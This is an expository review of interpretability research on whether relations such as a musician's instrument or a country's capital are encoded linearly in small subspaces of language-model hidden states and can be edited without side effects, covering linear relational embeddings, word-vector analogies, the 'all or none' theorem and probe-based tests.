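# Whether relations in large language models occupy small subspaces that can be edited in isolation

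## What it would mean to isolate a relation inside a language model

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and many of their correct predictions depend on relations. A relation is a link of one type between two things, such as "capital of", which links France to Paris. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside such networks, have looked for relations in the lists of numbers a model calculates as it processes a sentence. Several groups have reported that some relations occupy only a small part of the space of possible values for these numbers, and that changing this part changes the model's answers. If each relation were confined to its own part of the space, an engineer could correct one kind of association and leave the rest of the model as it was. How well a relation can be isolated depends on the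 relation, the method and what is meant by "the relation". Papers do not always make clear how much their results depend on that definition.

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an edit made inside GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. GPT-J normally continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". The researchers calculated a vector and added it to GPT-J's internal representation of the name, and the continuation became "guitar live with his band". An isolated edit should leave other outputs unchanged: a prompt about Davis's birthplace should still produce Alton, Illinois, the musician Carol Jantsch should still play the tuba, and a bread recipe should come out as before. Editing was a side matter in the paper. The researchers judged side effects by reading samples of the new continuations, which they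 found fluent, and did not count changed birthplaces.

An off-target effect is any change in behaviour that an edit was not meant to cause. Different papers call the absence of such effects specificity, locality or isolation. Some changes beyond the edited fact are legitimate because they follow from it. If an edit changes Davis's instrument to the guitar, the completion of a prompt about whether his instrument has strings should change too. Anyone testing an edit therefore has to decide beforehand which changes follow from it and which count against it.

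### Tokens, layers and directions

Researchers write facts of this kind as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and holds a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. A layer is one round of computation that updates each token's vector using its previous value and the vectors of earlier tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that this vector has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, an older model, and over 4,000 in the smallest Llama 2. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token.

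In GPT-J, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in the Miles Davis edit the model computes the hidden state at "Davis" without access to "plays the". Given the same preceding text, the state would be identical if the sentence went on "was born in". One vector therefore has to serve every fact that the model later draws from the name, and Hernandez and colleagues describe it as containing both the trumpet and the birth in Alton by the halfway point of the network. The hard test is therefore whether the edit leaves Davis's birthplace unchanged. Leaving Jantsch's tuba unchanged is easier, because the edit touches a single hidden state during a single run, and a separate prompt about her runs on an unmodified model. The edit could affect her tuba only if someone added the same vector to her hidden state, put both musicians into one prompt, or wrote the change permanently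 into the model's weights.

Geometric terms describe which part of a hidden state an edit changes. A hidden state of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector, and moving along it means adding a multiple of it to the state. A subspace contains every combination of a few chosen directions, so one direction spans a line and two independent directions span a plane. A matrix converts one vector into another, and its rank is the number of independent input directions its output depends on. If the rank is 1, the output changes with movement along one direction but not with movement perpendicular to it, however large. The directions that don't affect the output form the matrix's null space.

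### What papers call a relation's representation

Three different objects go by this name in the literature, and they sit at different tokens.

In one sense, a relation is the map from subject to object. For the relation between musicians and their instruments, this function takes the hidden state for Miles Davis to a state from which the model outputs "trumpet", and the hidden state for Carol Jantsch to one from which it outputs "tuba". The simplest useful form of the map is a matrix plus an offset, R(s) = W_r s + b_r, where s is the subject's hidden state. Hernandez and colleagues fitted this form to GPT-J. Isolating the relation in this sense means finding the directions in s that affect W_r s.

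Another is the signal for which relation the prompt is about. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for it at the last token of the prompt. They added noise to the words for either the subject or the relation, then restored the original hidden states one at a time to see whether the correct answer became probable again. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the last-token states from about layer 4 to layer 15 carried an effect of the relation but not of the subject, while deeper states carried both. Wang and colleagues then copied last-token states from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt that paired another country with another relation. When the copied layers ended between layers 9 and 17, the model output the second country's capital in 88.3% of cases. When they ended between layers 18 and 32, it did so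 in only 3.3% of cases and output the first country's capital in 94.1%, because the copied states now carried the subject as well as the relation. So up to about the middle of the network, the last-token states represent something like "capital of" separately from any particular country.

The remaining object is a record of which entities are related in a passage, and how. If Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm in a passage, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, stored knowledge won't help answer a question about Jose. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that the hidden state at a word such as "Berlin" encodes two index numbers, one for the person's place in the order of mention and one for the relation's, so "relation 2" is whichever relation the passage introduced second. A regression recovers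 both numbers from two to five directions, and the states lie on a rough grid with one cell for each pair of person and relation.

Editing each of these objects would have a different effect. Editing the activation at the name "Davis" along the directions that W_r reads swaps the instrument. Editing the relation signal at the end of the prompt makes the model output a birthplace instead of an instrument, but leaves the facts about Davis unchanged. Moving from one cell to the next on the grid makes the model pick another word from the same passage. A claim to have found "the subspace of a relation" is hard to judge unless it is clear which of these objects the researchers looked for.

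### Reading it, changing it, and leaving the rest alone

Evidence that a relation can be read from a subspace usually comes from a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the hidden states contain the information in a form that a simple function can extract, but later layers may not use it. Hernandez and colleagues raise this concern about their own linear maps, whose success at prediction might be "correlative rather than causal".

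Finding causes requires intervening in the model. Activation patching replaces all or part of a hidden state with the corresponding values from another input, and the researcher checks whether the output changes. Hernandez and colleagues used full replacement as an upper bound for their edits. When they replaced the hidden state for Miles Davis with the one for Cat Stevens, the model output "guitar". This is about as strong as a causal intervention gets, but it doesn't isolate the relation, because it also brings in whatever else that state encodes about Cat Stevens.

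Finer interventions change the state only within a chosen subspace, and careful studies compare the effect with that of changing a random subspace. When Dai and colleagues pushed hidden states along the directions they had found, accuracy fell steeply, while pushes along random directions had little or no effect. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline for Llama-3.1 70B, on antonyms and on countries and their capitals. It deletes the subspace to test whether the model can do the task without it, and deletes everything outside the subspace to test whether the subspace alone is enough. Such controls support the causal claim well, but they don't test isolation, because they compare two sets of directions on one task. Testing isolation requires measuring the effects of one edit on many tasks.

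The usual theoretical framework, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that models represent concepts as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) set out an influential version in three parts: all pairs of words that differ in one concept (king and queen, man and woman) share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. None of these parts includes a condition on other concepts, so they don't guarantee that a concept can be edited in isolation. That condition comes from a further assumption, causal separability, which *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes. Under this assumption, logically unrelated concepts can be changed independently. It is paired with a way of measuring angles that makes their directions perpendicular. The assumption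 matters for editing because one representation may span several concepts, in which case, according to another survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), changing one attribute may unpredictably alter others.

The assumption looks doubtful, at least for broad behaviours. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) removed small subspaces tied to one behaviour from models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that other behaviours also shifted. The overlap between subspaces only partly predicted the size of these shifts.

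### A condition for leaving another relation alone

The isolation claim has a simple mathematical core. Suppose the model obtains the object of some relation q through a function f_q of the subject's hidden state h. For a small edit d,

f_q(h + d) ≈ f_q(h) + W_q d

where the matrix W_q contains the rates at which the result changes as each coordinate of h changes. To first order, then, the edit leaves q alone only if **W_q d = 0**. In other words, d has to lie in the null space of W_q. Meanwhile the edit has to do its job on the target relation r, so W_r d must equal the desired change, which is not zero.

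An example in three dimensions shows the consequences. Let r be Davis's instrument and q his birthplace, and let each relation read a single number from the hidden state, with W_r = (1, 0, 0) and W_q = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The shortest edit that moves r by 1 is (1, 0, 0), but it also moves q by 0.6. The edit (1, -0.75, 0) still moves r by 1 and leaves q unchanged, since 0.6 - 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. This edit is longer, with a length of √(1 + 0.5625) = 1.25 rather than 1.

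The shortest protected edit is 1/sin θ times as long as the unprotected one, where θ is the angle between the two directions. In the example, cos θ is 0.6, so the protected edit is 1.25 times as long. At a cosine of 0.99 it is about seven times as long, and if both relations read the same direction, no protected edit exists. Longer edits are also less reliable, because the error in the approximation above grows roughly with the square of the length of d. An edit that cancels the first-order effect on q can therefore introduce a second-order one.

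Each additional protected relation leaves less freedom in choosing the edit. Add a relation p with W_p = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the three requirements (move r by 1, leave q alone, leave p alone) fix the edit completely, at (1, -0.75, 0.5625). A fourth relation that reads the third coordinate then shifts by 0.5625, and preventing that would mean giving up one of the three requirements. Real hidden states have far more dimensions, but a relation may also read far more than one direction. If each relation read 100 independent directions (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), sixteen of them would exhaust the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2-XL, and about forty would exhaust 4,000. The test set of Hernandez and colleagues alone contains 47 relations. Protected relations use up fewer dimensions when they share directions with one another, but sharing directions with the target leaves fewer ways to edit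 it. Some methods for editing a model's weights impose the same null-space condition on the weight change, so they are limited by the same number of dimensions.

Small leaks are easy to achieve in high-dimensional spaces. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√4000, or 0.016. Lee and colleagues report that this weakened earlier findings that had treated near-right angles between concept directions as evidence that the concepts were separate, because random vectors do about as well. A near-zero cosine between the directions for "instrument" and "birthplace" would suggest that an edit to one would leak little into the other, but it would not be evidence of how the model organises its knowledge.

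Angles and lengths also depend on the coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that some of the quantities researchers measure change when the same model is described differently. If we stretch one axis of the hidden space and shrink the weights that read from it by the same factor, every output stays the same, but the length of an edit and its angle to other directions may change. The condition W_q d = 0 still holds, because the changes to W_q and d cancel in their product. The figure of 1.25 is not preserved, though it can still be used to compare two edits within one description of one model.

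In practice, the condition is only as reliable as W_q, which is estimated for one layer from a sample of prompts and exists only for relations the researcher thought to include. The condition is also stricter than most behavioural tests, which use only the most probable answer. If a shift of 0.6 in the birthplace readout leaves Alton as the most probable answer, a count of changed answers would record no side effect, even though the probabilities have moved and a second edit might change the answer.

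### Matrices and offsets before transformers

The idea of representing a relation as a matrix is older than large language models. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, technical report 2000, journal version 2001) gave every concept a short vector and every relation a square matrix. Multiplying the vector for a boy named Colin by the matrix for "aunt" should give a vector near those of his aunts. The program adjusted all vectors and matrices together so that each product was close to the right answer and far from the wrong ones, because training for closeness alone shrinks everything to zero. The main test used two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, which yield 112 triples of person, relation and person. With three-dimensional vectors and 12 triples held out, the program completed all 12. It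 also found both of Colin's aunts when neither fact had appeared in training.

Using so few dimensions makes relations harder to isolate. When Paccanaro and Hinton tried a variant with six relations in only two dimensions, several pairs of people, including the married couple Christopher and Penelope, ended up with identical vectors, and 14 of the 112 answers were wrong. Even in three dimensions, a relation matrix of full rank has no null space, so any change to a person's vector changes the result of applying that relation. The model was also designed to represent relations as linear maps, so the experiment shows that such maps can represent a family tree but leaves open whether a network trained on ordinary text would learn anything similar.

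Word vectors, which simpler networks learn from large amounts of text, one per word, seemed to show that a relation could be isolated. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reported that each relation in them corresponds to a "relation-specific vector offset". *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) gives the famous example, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". An offset is the map R(s) = W_r s + b_r with W_r set to the identity matrix, so the relation only adds b_r to s. Its test set has 19,544 such questions in fourteen categories, and skip-gram, one of the paper's new models, answered 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the syntactic ones correctly. The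 paper notes in parentheses that the search for the nearest word excludes the words in the question.

Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers greatly affects the results. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) reused the same questions but allowed every word as an answer. For problems such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?", the computed vector was still closest to the word it started from ("scream") in 93% of cases, and closest to the other given word ("debugging") in 5%. Linzen then restored the exclusion and tested methods that ignored or reversed the offset. For plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour of the given noun scored 70%, and moving in the opposite direction to the offset still scored 45%. A plural lies close to its singular, so it is often the nearest remaining word once the singular is excluded.

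The offset method beat these baselines in every category, so some of the structure was real. Its accuracy varied with the relation, from 13% to 90% in one set of vectors, and with the test. Lee and colleagues cite results in which GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared offsets with human judgments of how similar two relations are. It also found that some relations fit much better than others, with limits that come from the geometry itself.

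Linzen's figures for American cities and their states show one such limit. Accuracy was 69% from city to state and 17% from state to city, although both tasks use the same offset. Linzen attributes the gap to many cities sharing one state. If a single offset led exactly from Sacramento to California and from Los Angeles to California, the two cities would need the same vector. A matrix can map two different city vectors to California by ignoring the directions in which they differ.

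## Linear maps from subject to object

Hernandez and colleagues looked for matrices like those of Paccanaro and Hinton in transformers, even though transformers weren't designed to use them. They tested GPT-J, GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B on 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts. Twenty-six of the relations are factual, such as the city where a company has its headquarters. The others concern common sense (the colour of a fruit), language (an adjective and its opposite) and bias (the gender a model associates with an occupation). The results describe small models of an earlier generation, released between 2019 and 2023, and most of the detailed results are for GPT-J alone.

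### Taking the map from the model's own derivatives

Let s be the hidden state at the last token of the subject, after some chosen layer. Let o be the hidden state after the last layer at the end of the prompt, from which the model computes the probabilities for the first token of its answer. For a fixed prompt, everything the network does between these two points is a function F, so o = F(s). F contains many nonlinear steps, but it too has a first-order approximation near any particular subject s₀:

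F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s₀)(s − s₀)

Here J(s₀) is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates of change. Multiplying out gives J(s₀) times s plus a constant offset, F(s₀) − J(s₀)s₀.

Any smooth function has such an approximation near a point, so its existence is no evidence about relations. The claim under test is that a single matrix and a single offset work for all subjects of a relation. Hernandez and colleagues calculated both at eight example subjects and took the averages:

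W = average of J(sᵢ)

b = average of F(sᵢ) − J(sᵢ)sᵢ

They called the result a linear relational embedding (LRE), a term taken from Paccanaro and Hinton. For each example, they put the other seven facts at the start of the prompt to show the model what kind of answer to give. The averaging assumes that F(s) = Ws + b + ε(s), where the error ε and its derivative both average to zero over subjects. Unlike a linear probe, W is not trained on labelled answers. It is the average of the model's derivatives at the eight subjects.

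The averaged matrix turned out to be too weak. When the researchers followed F along the line from one subject's state to another's, o changed by more than W predicted: 2.5 times more for athletes and their sports, and 4.3 times more for first names and the birthplaces a model associates with them. They connect the problem with layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors to a standard size, so that the network passes on a change in a vector's direction but not in its length. Their remedy was to multiply the matrix by a constant:

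LRE(s) = βWs + b

For GPT-J, the correction factor β is 2.25 for all relations. With β at 0, the map gives every subject the same answer and matches the model 17% of the time, averaged over relations. The match rate rises to 43% at 1, the value from the derivation, and to 59% at 2.25. If F were linear across subjects, its Jacobian would be the same everywhere and no correction would be necessary. The need for a correction therefore shows that F is not linear across subjects, even for relations where a linear map gives the right word.

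### How often the map agrees with the model

To measure faithfulness, the researchers applied each map to new subjects and checked whether its top token matched the full model's. They used only facts that GPT-J answered correctly, about half the total, and repeated each test with 24 random choices of the eight examples. For almost half the relations, the map gave the model's answer more than 60% of the time. The rate was 98% for comparative adjectives, 95% for past tenses and 88% for capitals, but only 7% for people's fathers. For company CEOs, no linear method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J names dozens of them correctly.

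Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations linear maps capture worst have people or companies as answers. They suggest that the range of possible answers may be too large to encode linearly at a single layer. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* offers two other possible explanations. Attention (the mechanism that moves information between tokens) may add some facts directly at the end of the prompt, so that they never reach the subject's hidden state. Some correct answers may also be guesses. For example, GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood.

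High scores are easier to reach when there are few possible answers. The map for the gender associated with an occupation scores 98%, but only two answers are possible, so guessing would score about 50%. The 98% for comparatives is much more impressive because the data contain 57 different answers. Scoring only the first token can also inflate results. Many universities' names begin with "University of", and only 54% of the universities in the data have a first token that no other shares, so the 64% for people's universities is probably too high.

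The controls suggest that the map captures more than word identity. Maps computed from the subject's initial embedding, before any layer had processed it, were less faithful, as were a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples and a plain offset, s + b, the arithmetic behind the "king" and "queen" analogy. The wording of the prompt made little difference, with four ways of asking for a capital scoring between 84% and 87%. The maps also worked about as well on states from prompts that contained only the subject, which is consistent with the model using one state for every fact about a subject.

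For athletes and their sports, faithfulness held up until layer 17 and collapsed in later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the state switches from describing the current word to predicting the next one. When the sport came immediately after the athlete's name in the prompt, so that the two tasks coincided, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

The maps can also recover facts that the model does not output. Each of 11,891 prompts stated a falsehood twice, for example that the capital city of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J almost always repeated the falsehood, and its top answer was true in only 2% of cases. The map for the relation, applied to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject ("England" in this example), ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%.

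### Word forms and the role of the offset

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) tested the LRE's matrix separately from its offset. It adapted the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has forty relations with fifty word pairs each, and compared the full map with the matrix alone, Ws. On 14 relations of morphology (the ways words change form, such as plurals and past tenses), the matrix alone was 90% faithful to GPT-J, and the full map was 95% faithful. On the other relations the gap was much wider, with 40% for the matrix alone and 61% for the full map. Adding only an offset to the subject's state could not reproduce the morphology. An older Llama model with 7 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

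Xia and Kalita also tested Llama in other languages, using one relation of each kind. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full map 68%. For things and their colours, the matrix alone scored 19% and the full map 70%, while adding only the offset to the subject's state scored 45%.

The offset is the same for every subject, so it can't hold information about any particular one. It can raise the scores of colour words in general, and perhaps of the most common colours, which would explain why it does so well on colour relations. It can't turn both "walk" into "walked" and "jump" into "jumped", because each answer has to contain the subject word. The matrix for a morphological relation must therefore pass on much of the word's identity. Nearly every other relation involving the word needs that identity too, which makes the morphological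 relation harder to edit in isolation. Xia and Kalita made no edits, so their result applies only to reading relations.

### Editing by running the map backwards

To test whether the model uses what their maps read, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the maps and used them to calculate edits. Suppose the map takes Miles Davis's state s to o, from which the model outputs "trumpet", and takes Cat Stevens's state s′ to o′, from which it outputs "guitar". Subtracting one equation from the other removes the offset:

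o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

Solving for the difference between the subjects gives the change to make at "Davis":

Δs = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, they left out the factor 1/β because larger edits worked better. With β at 2.25, this makes the edit more than twice the length given by their fitted map.

Inverting W directly would not work. Any matrix splits into channels, each of which takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and writes the result along one output direction. An inverse divides by the singular values, so the channels with the least effect on the output get the largest changes. For example, W = diag(2, 0.01) doubles the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a hundredth. To change the output by (2, 0.1), the full inverse gives the edit (1, 10). Nearly all of this edit lies along the second coordinate, which barely affects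 the output, and it produces only the change of 0.1, which may be noise. A rank-1 inverse keeps only the channel with the larger singular value and gives the edit (1, 0). This edit misses the 0.1 but is about a tenth as long, and therefore more reliable.

The shorter edit may also disturb other relations less. If the output for a person's birthplace depended on the second coordinate with a weight of 1, the full inverse would shift that output by 10, while the rank-1 inverse would leave it unchanged. This benefit would be accidental, because the method drops the directions that matter least to the target relation, regardless of their effect on other relations.

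Hernandez and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the new object became the model's top prediction. They searched for the best layer and rank for each relation, and average success with those settings was 0.81, against an average faithfulness of 0.59. Their scores for some of the relations in GPT-J show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Relation | Different objects | Faithfulness | Edit success | Best rank |
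|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 121 |
| Occupation and gender | 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 34 |
| Country and capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 68 |
| Adjective and antonym | 95 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 243 |
| Person and instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 198 |
| City and country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 115 |
| Star and constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 152 |
| Person and father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 217 |
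| Company and CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 173 |

Editing is easier than decoding in one respect. A faithful map has to approximate all the remaining layers well enough to predict the right word. An edit only has to move the subject's state close enough to another subject's for the model's own nonlinear layers to produce the other subject's object. This would explain why nearly a third of the edits to CEOs succeed although the map rarely predicts the right CEO. Successful edits therefore don't show that the relation is linear.

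They do show that the edited directions affect the answer. In the relations that the researchers plotted layer by layer, the edit's success rose and fell with that of replacing the whole state by s′. Two cruder interventions, which wrote the answer's own vector into the subject's position, behaved differently, so the edit does not work simply by inserting the answer there. These comparisons do not rule out that the edit succeeds partly through directions the model does not normally use.

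The inverse map also determines which part of the other subject the edit copies. If the linear map were exact, multiplying o′ − o by a rank-198 inverse would return the part of s′ − s that lies in the 198 input directions with the largest singular values, scaled by β. The edit would copy that part of Cat Stevens's representation into Miles Davis's and leave the rest of Davis's unchanged. Whether the edit preserves Davis's birthplace depends on how much of that information lies in those 198 directions.

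The researchers checked for side effects only by reading sample continuations, which doesn't answer this. They describe the edited state as an approximation of s′, so the ideal result would be the other subject's state. In one sample, they edited the verb "close" so that GPT-J gave its past tense as "walked". The edit may have changed only the past tense, or it may have turned "close" into something like "walk", in which case GPT-J would also get the meaning and the "-ing" form wrong. Testing only the past tense can't show which happened.

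### How many directions a relation takes up

Hernandez and colleagues varied the rank of the inverse to see how many dimensions an edit needs. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, edits succeeded more often as the rank rose to about 256, and less often beyond that. The best rank for individual relations ranged from 17, for the gender of first names, to 243, for antonyms. These ranks are all less than 6% of the available dimensions, which is the main evidence in their work that relations occupy small subspaces.

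The decline after rank 256 is weak evidence by itself, because dividing by small, noisy singular values would spoil the inverse of almost any matrix estimated from eight examples. The faithfulness scores are more informative. They also rose with rank at first but stayed level at higher ranks, so the remaining 3,840 or so directions add little to the map's ability to pick the model's answer.

Still, 198 directions is surprisingly many for the relation between musicians and their instruments, because the data contain only six instruments. A linear map chooses among six answers by comparing their scores. The choice depends on five differences between scores, so at most five directions in the subject's state can affect it. The edit may need more directions because "guitar" must score higher than every other word in the vocabulary, or because later layers respond properly only when the state resembles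 the state for a real guitarist in many respects. Either way, the rank at which this editing method works best is an unreliable guide to the number of dimensions the relation occupies.

Taken at face value, the ranks are also too large for the relations to occupy completely separate subspaces. The best ranks of the 46 relations with published scores add up to about 5,600, well over the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. The sum is only a rough guide because the ranks come from different layers, but subspaces of these sizes could not all fit in one hidden state without sharing directions. If the five-direction argument is closer to the truth, the subspaces would easily be small enough to fit. These experiments can't settle whether the relations are separate, because they tested each relation's map only on that relation and never on questions about another.

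### One direction for each answer

*Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* uses the same inverse to obtain something much smaller, a single direction in the space of subject states for each pair of relation and answer, such as "located in the country: France". To compute this direction, the method takes the vectors that represent "France" as an answer, subtracts the offset, multiplies by the low-rank inverse, averages the results and scales the average to length 1. It classifies a city by finding the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the city's state. To change a city's country from France to Germany, it subtracts the French direction from the city's state and adds the German one.

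In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, these directions classified subjects with an accuracy of 0.81. The study measured accuracy against the correct answer, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. A support vector machine, a standard kind of linear classifier, reached 0.73, and directions made by averaging the states of all subjects with the same answer reached 0.70. The methods differed more in editing, where the inverted maps succeeded at a rate of 0.78, the support vector machine at 0.69 and the averaged directions at 0.55. In GPT-J, the inverted maps again made better edits than the support vector machine (0.84 against 0.76), but they were not reliably better at classification. Across five random splits of the data, each of the two methods was significantly better in one split, and the difference was not significant in the other three.

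These success rates are not comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues. An edit counted as successful here if the new answer became more probable than the old one, even if a third word was more probable than both. The edit also changed the subject's state at every layer instead of at just one. This helps because, after a change at a single deep layer, later tokens can still get information about the original subject from earlier layers. But changing every layer also gives the edit more chances to disturb other facts, and the study did not test any other facts.

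Its comparisons show that the best directions for classifying are not always the best for editing. In GPT-J, averaged states classified almost as well as the support vector machine (0.73 against 0.75) but were far worse for editing (0.56 against 0.76). Directions from earlier layers changed the output more reliably, while those from later layers classified better, probably because the network had by then added more information about the subject.

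The best rank for the inverse was about 200 of Llama 2's 4,096 dimensions, close to the figure for GPT-J. When the method estimated the matrix from only one example, a direction for France worked much better if the example was a city in another country. Accuracy was 0.69 when the example had a different answer and 0.31 when it had the same one. This difference remains unexplained. A matrix estimated at a single point evidently contains something peculiar to that point, and the study tentatively suggests that using a different answer acts as a kind of regularisation, which guards against fitting such peculiarities.

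### Whether linearity depends on how a model stores its vectors

Relations that have faithful linear maps in GPT-J tend to have them in GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B too, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.71. There was no obvious reason to expect this agreement between separately trained models. Two models could assign the same probabilities to every text and still use different internal vectors. If one represented capitals linearly and the other did not, linearity would depend on the parametrisation and not only on the probabilities. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) worked out when two such models can differ in this way.

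Marconato and colleagues treat a language model as two functions. One, f, turns a text x into the final hidden state f(x), and the other, g, assigns a vector g(y) to each possible next token y. The probability of y after x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), so the probabilities depend only on the dot products. They first prove that if two models have identical probabilities, an invertible linear transformation connects the parts of their vectors that affect the dot products, even if the models have different numbers of dimensions. Any other part of f can differ between the models in arbitrary, nonlinear ways.

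They then defined linearity for a relation. Let s be a text such as "Miles Davis", q a query such as "plays the", and s⌢q the two joined together. The relation is linear if a matrix A and an offset a exist such that

f(s⌢q) = A f(s) + a

for every text s. The equation has to hold only in the directions that distinguish the relevant answers, such as the names of instruments.

By the "all or none" theorem, if the relation is linear in one model, it is linear in every model that gives the same probabilities, provided that two conditions hold. The directions that distinguish the answers must lie in the part of g that affects the probabilities, and the directions of f(s) that A uses must lie in the part of f that affects the probabilities. Both conditions hold if the vectors f(x) span the whole space and the differences between token vectors do too.

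A small example shows why the second condition is necessary. Let f(s) consist of two numbers, u and v, and let every token vector have zero as its second entry, so that v never affects the next token directly. Suppose that adding the query changes the first number to v. The relation is then linear, because the new state is a linear function of the old one. A second model could store v³ instead of v and take the cube root when the query is added. Both models would give the same probabilities, but the relation would not be linear in the second. The condition excludes this case because A depends on a direction that has no effect on the next token after s.

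Where the theorem applies, a relation's linearity follows from the model's probabilities, so changing the coordinates can neither create nor destroy it. This resolves the worry about parametrisation only for idealised models, because the proof requires exactly equal probabilities and the same vocabulary, while separately trained models match only approximately at best. The theorem also leaves open whether a given relation is linear in all such models or in none, and why training should make any relation linear.

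The theorem also does not cover the hidden states in which Hernandez and colleagues found their maps. The function f gives the state after the last layer, whereas the best maps in GPT-J started from the initial embedding or one of the first eleven layers, and faithfulness to the model could fall sharply when maps started from later layers. The theorem does not constrain how two equivalent models arrange their middle layers.

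Marconato and colleagues point out that real models are more regular than the theorem requires. The theorem guarantees only that parallel differences between vectors, such as those from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest", stay parallel in the part of the space that affects the output. Plots of the full vectors often show the parallels too. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the choice of dimension, architecture or training method may favour some of the equivalent models over others. Their framework also includes a steering property close to isolation, in which changing f(s) alters the reply to one query but not to others. Relational linearity implies this property only under further conditions.

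### Testing whole distributions with a trained probe

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) turned this definition into an experiment on two newer models, Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Their "subjects" are whole sentences, and the relations link a sentence to its language, its tense, whether it is a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. For each sentence, they recorded the hidden state when the model read the sentence alone and the probabilities of the possible answers when the prompt also contained the question. They then trained a linear probe to predict the probabilities from the hidden state.

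The probe's training minimised the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p̂(y)]

p(y) is the model's probability for answer y, and p̂(y) is the probe's. The divergence is zero only if the two agree on every answer. If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and the probe gives it 0.6, their top answers match but the divergence is about 0.23. Divergence is therefore a stricter test than faithfulness. In Llama, for the language of a sentence, a support vector machine matched the model's top answers as well as the KL probe did, but its divergence was 0.79, while the KL probe's was 0.06.

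Llama's answers were close to linear for all four relations. At the middle layer, the divergence was 0.02 for tense, 0.04 for truth, 0.06 for language and 0.10 for fact or opinion. Probes trained on shuffled hidden states, which could learn only how common each answer was, had divergences between 0.49 and 2.04. Llama did poorly on fact or opinion, with an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and false answers) of 0.63 against the correct labels, but the probe scored 0.88 against Llama's own answers. The hidden state therefore contained information about how Llama would answer, including many of its mistakes.

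Gemma was less linear. Its divergence was 0.42 for truth and 2.19 for language, but both beat the shuffled baseline. On fact or opinion, it gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence. A constant is trivially linear, so that test measured little. The contrast between Gemma and Llama neither contradicts nor confirms the "all or none" theorem, which compares only models with identical probabilities. Valer and colleagues also departed from the definition by putting the question in the model's instructions, before the sentence, and most of their reported scores come from middle layers.

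The probe found linear structure that LREs missed. Valer and colleagues fitted LREs to the same relations and got results comparable to the probe's only for truth. They attribute this to the Jacobian approximation, which they consider crude and sensitive to settings. But the comparison was uneven, because the probe learned from several thousand sentences per relation, while the LRE learned from five and used a different prompt. They also tried values of β only up to 5, whereas Xia and Kalita had used 7. The best value was 5 in four of the eight combinations of model and relation, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap.

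Like any trained probe, the KL probe may also rely on cues that the model ignores, a risk the LRE was meant to avoid. Valer and colleagues made no edits and left steering to future work, so their results show that the answers can be read from the model, but not whether what the probe reads causes the model's output or can be edited in isolation.

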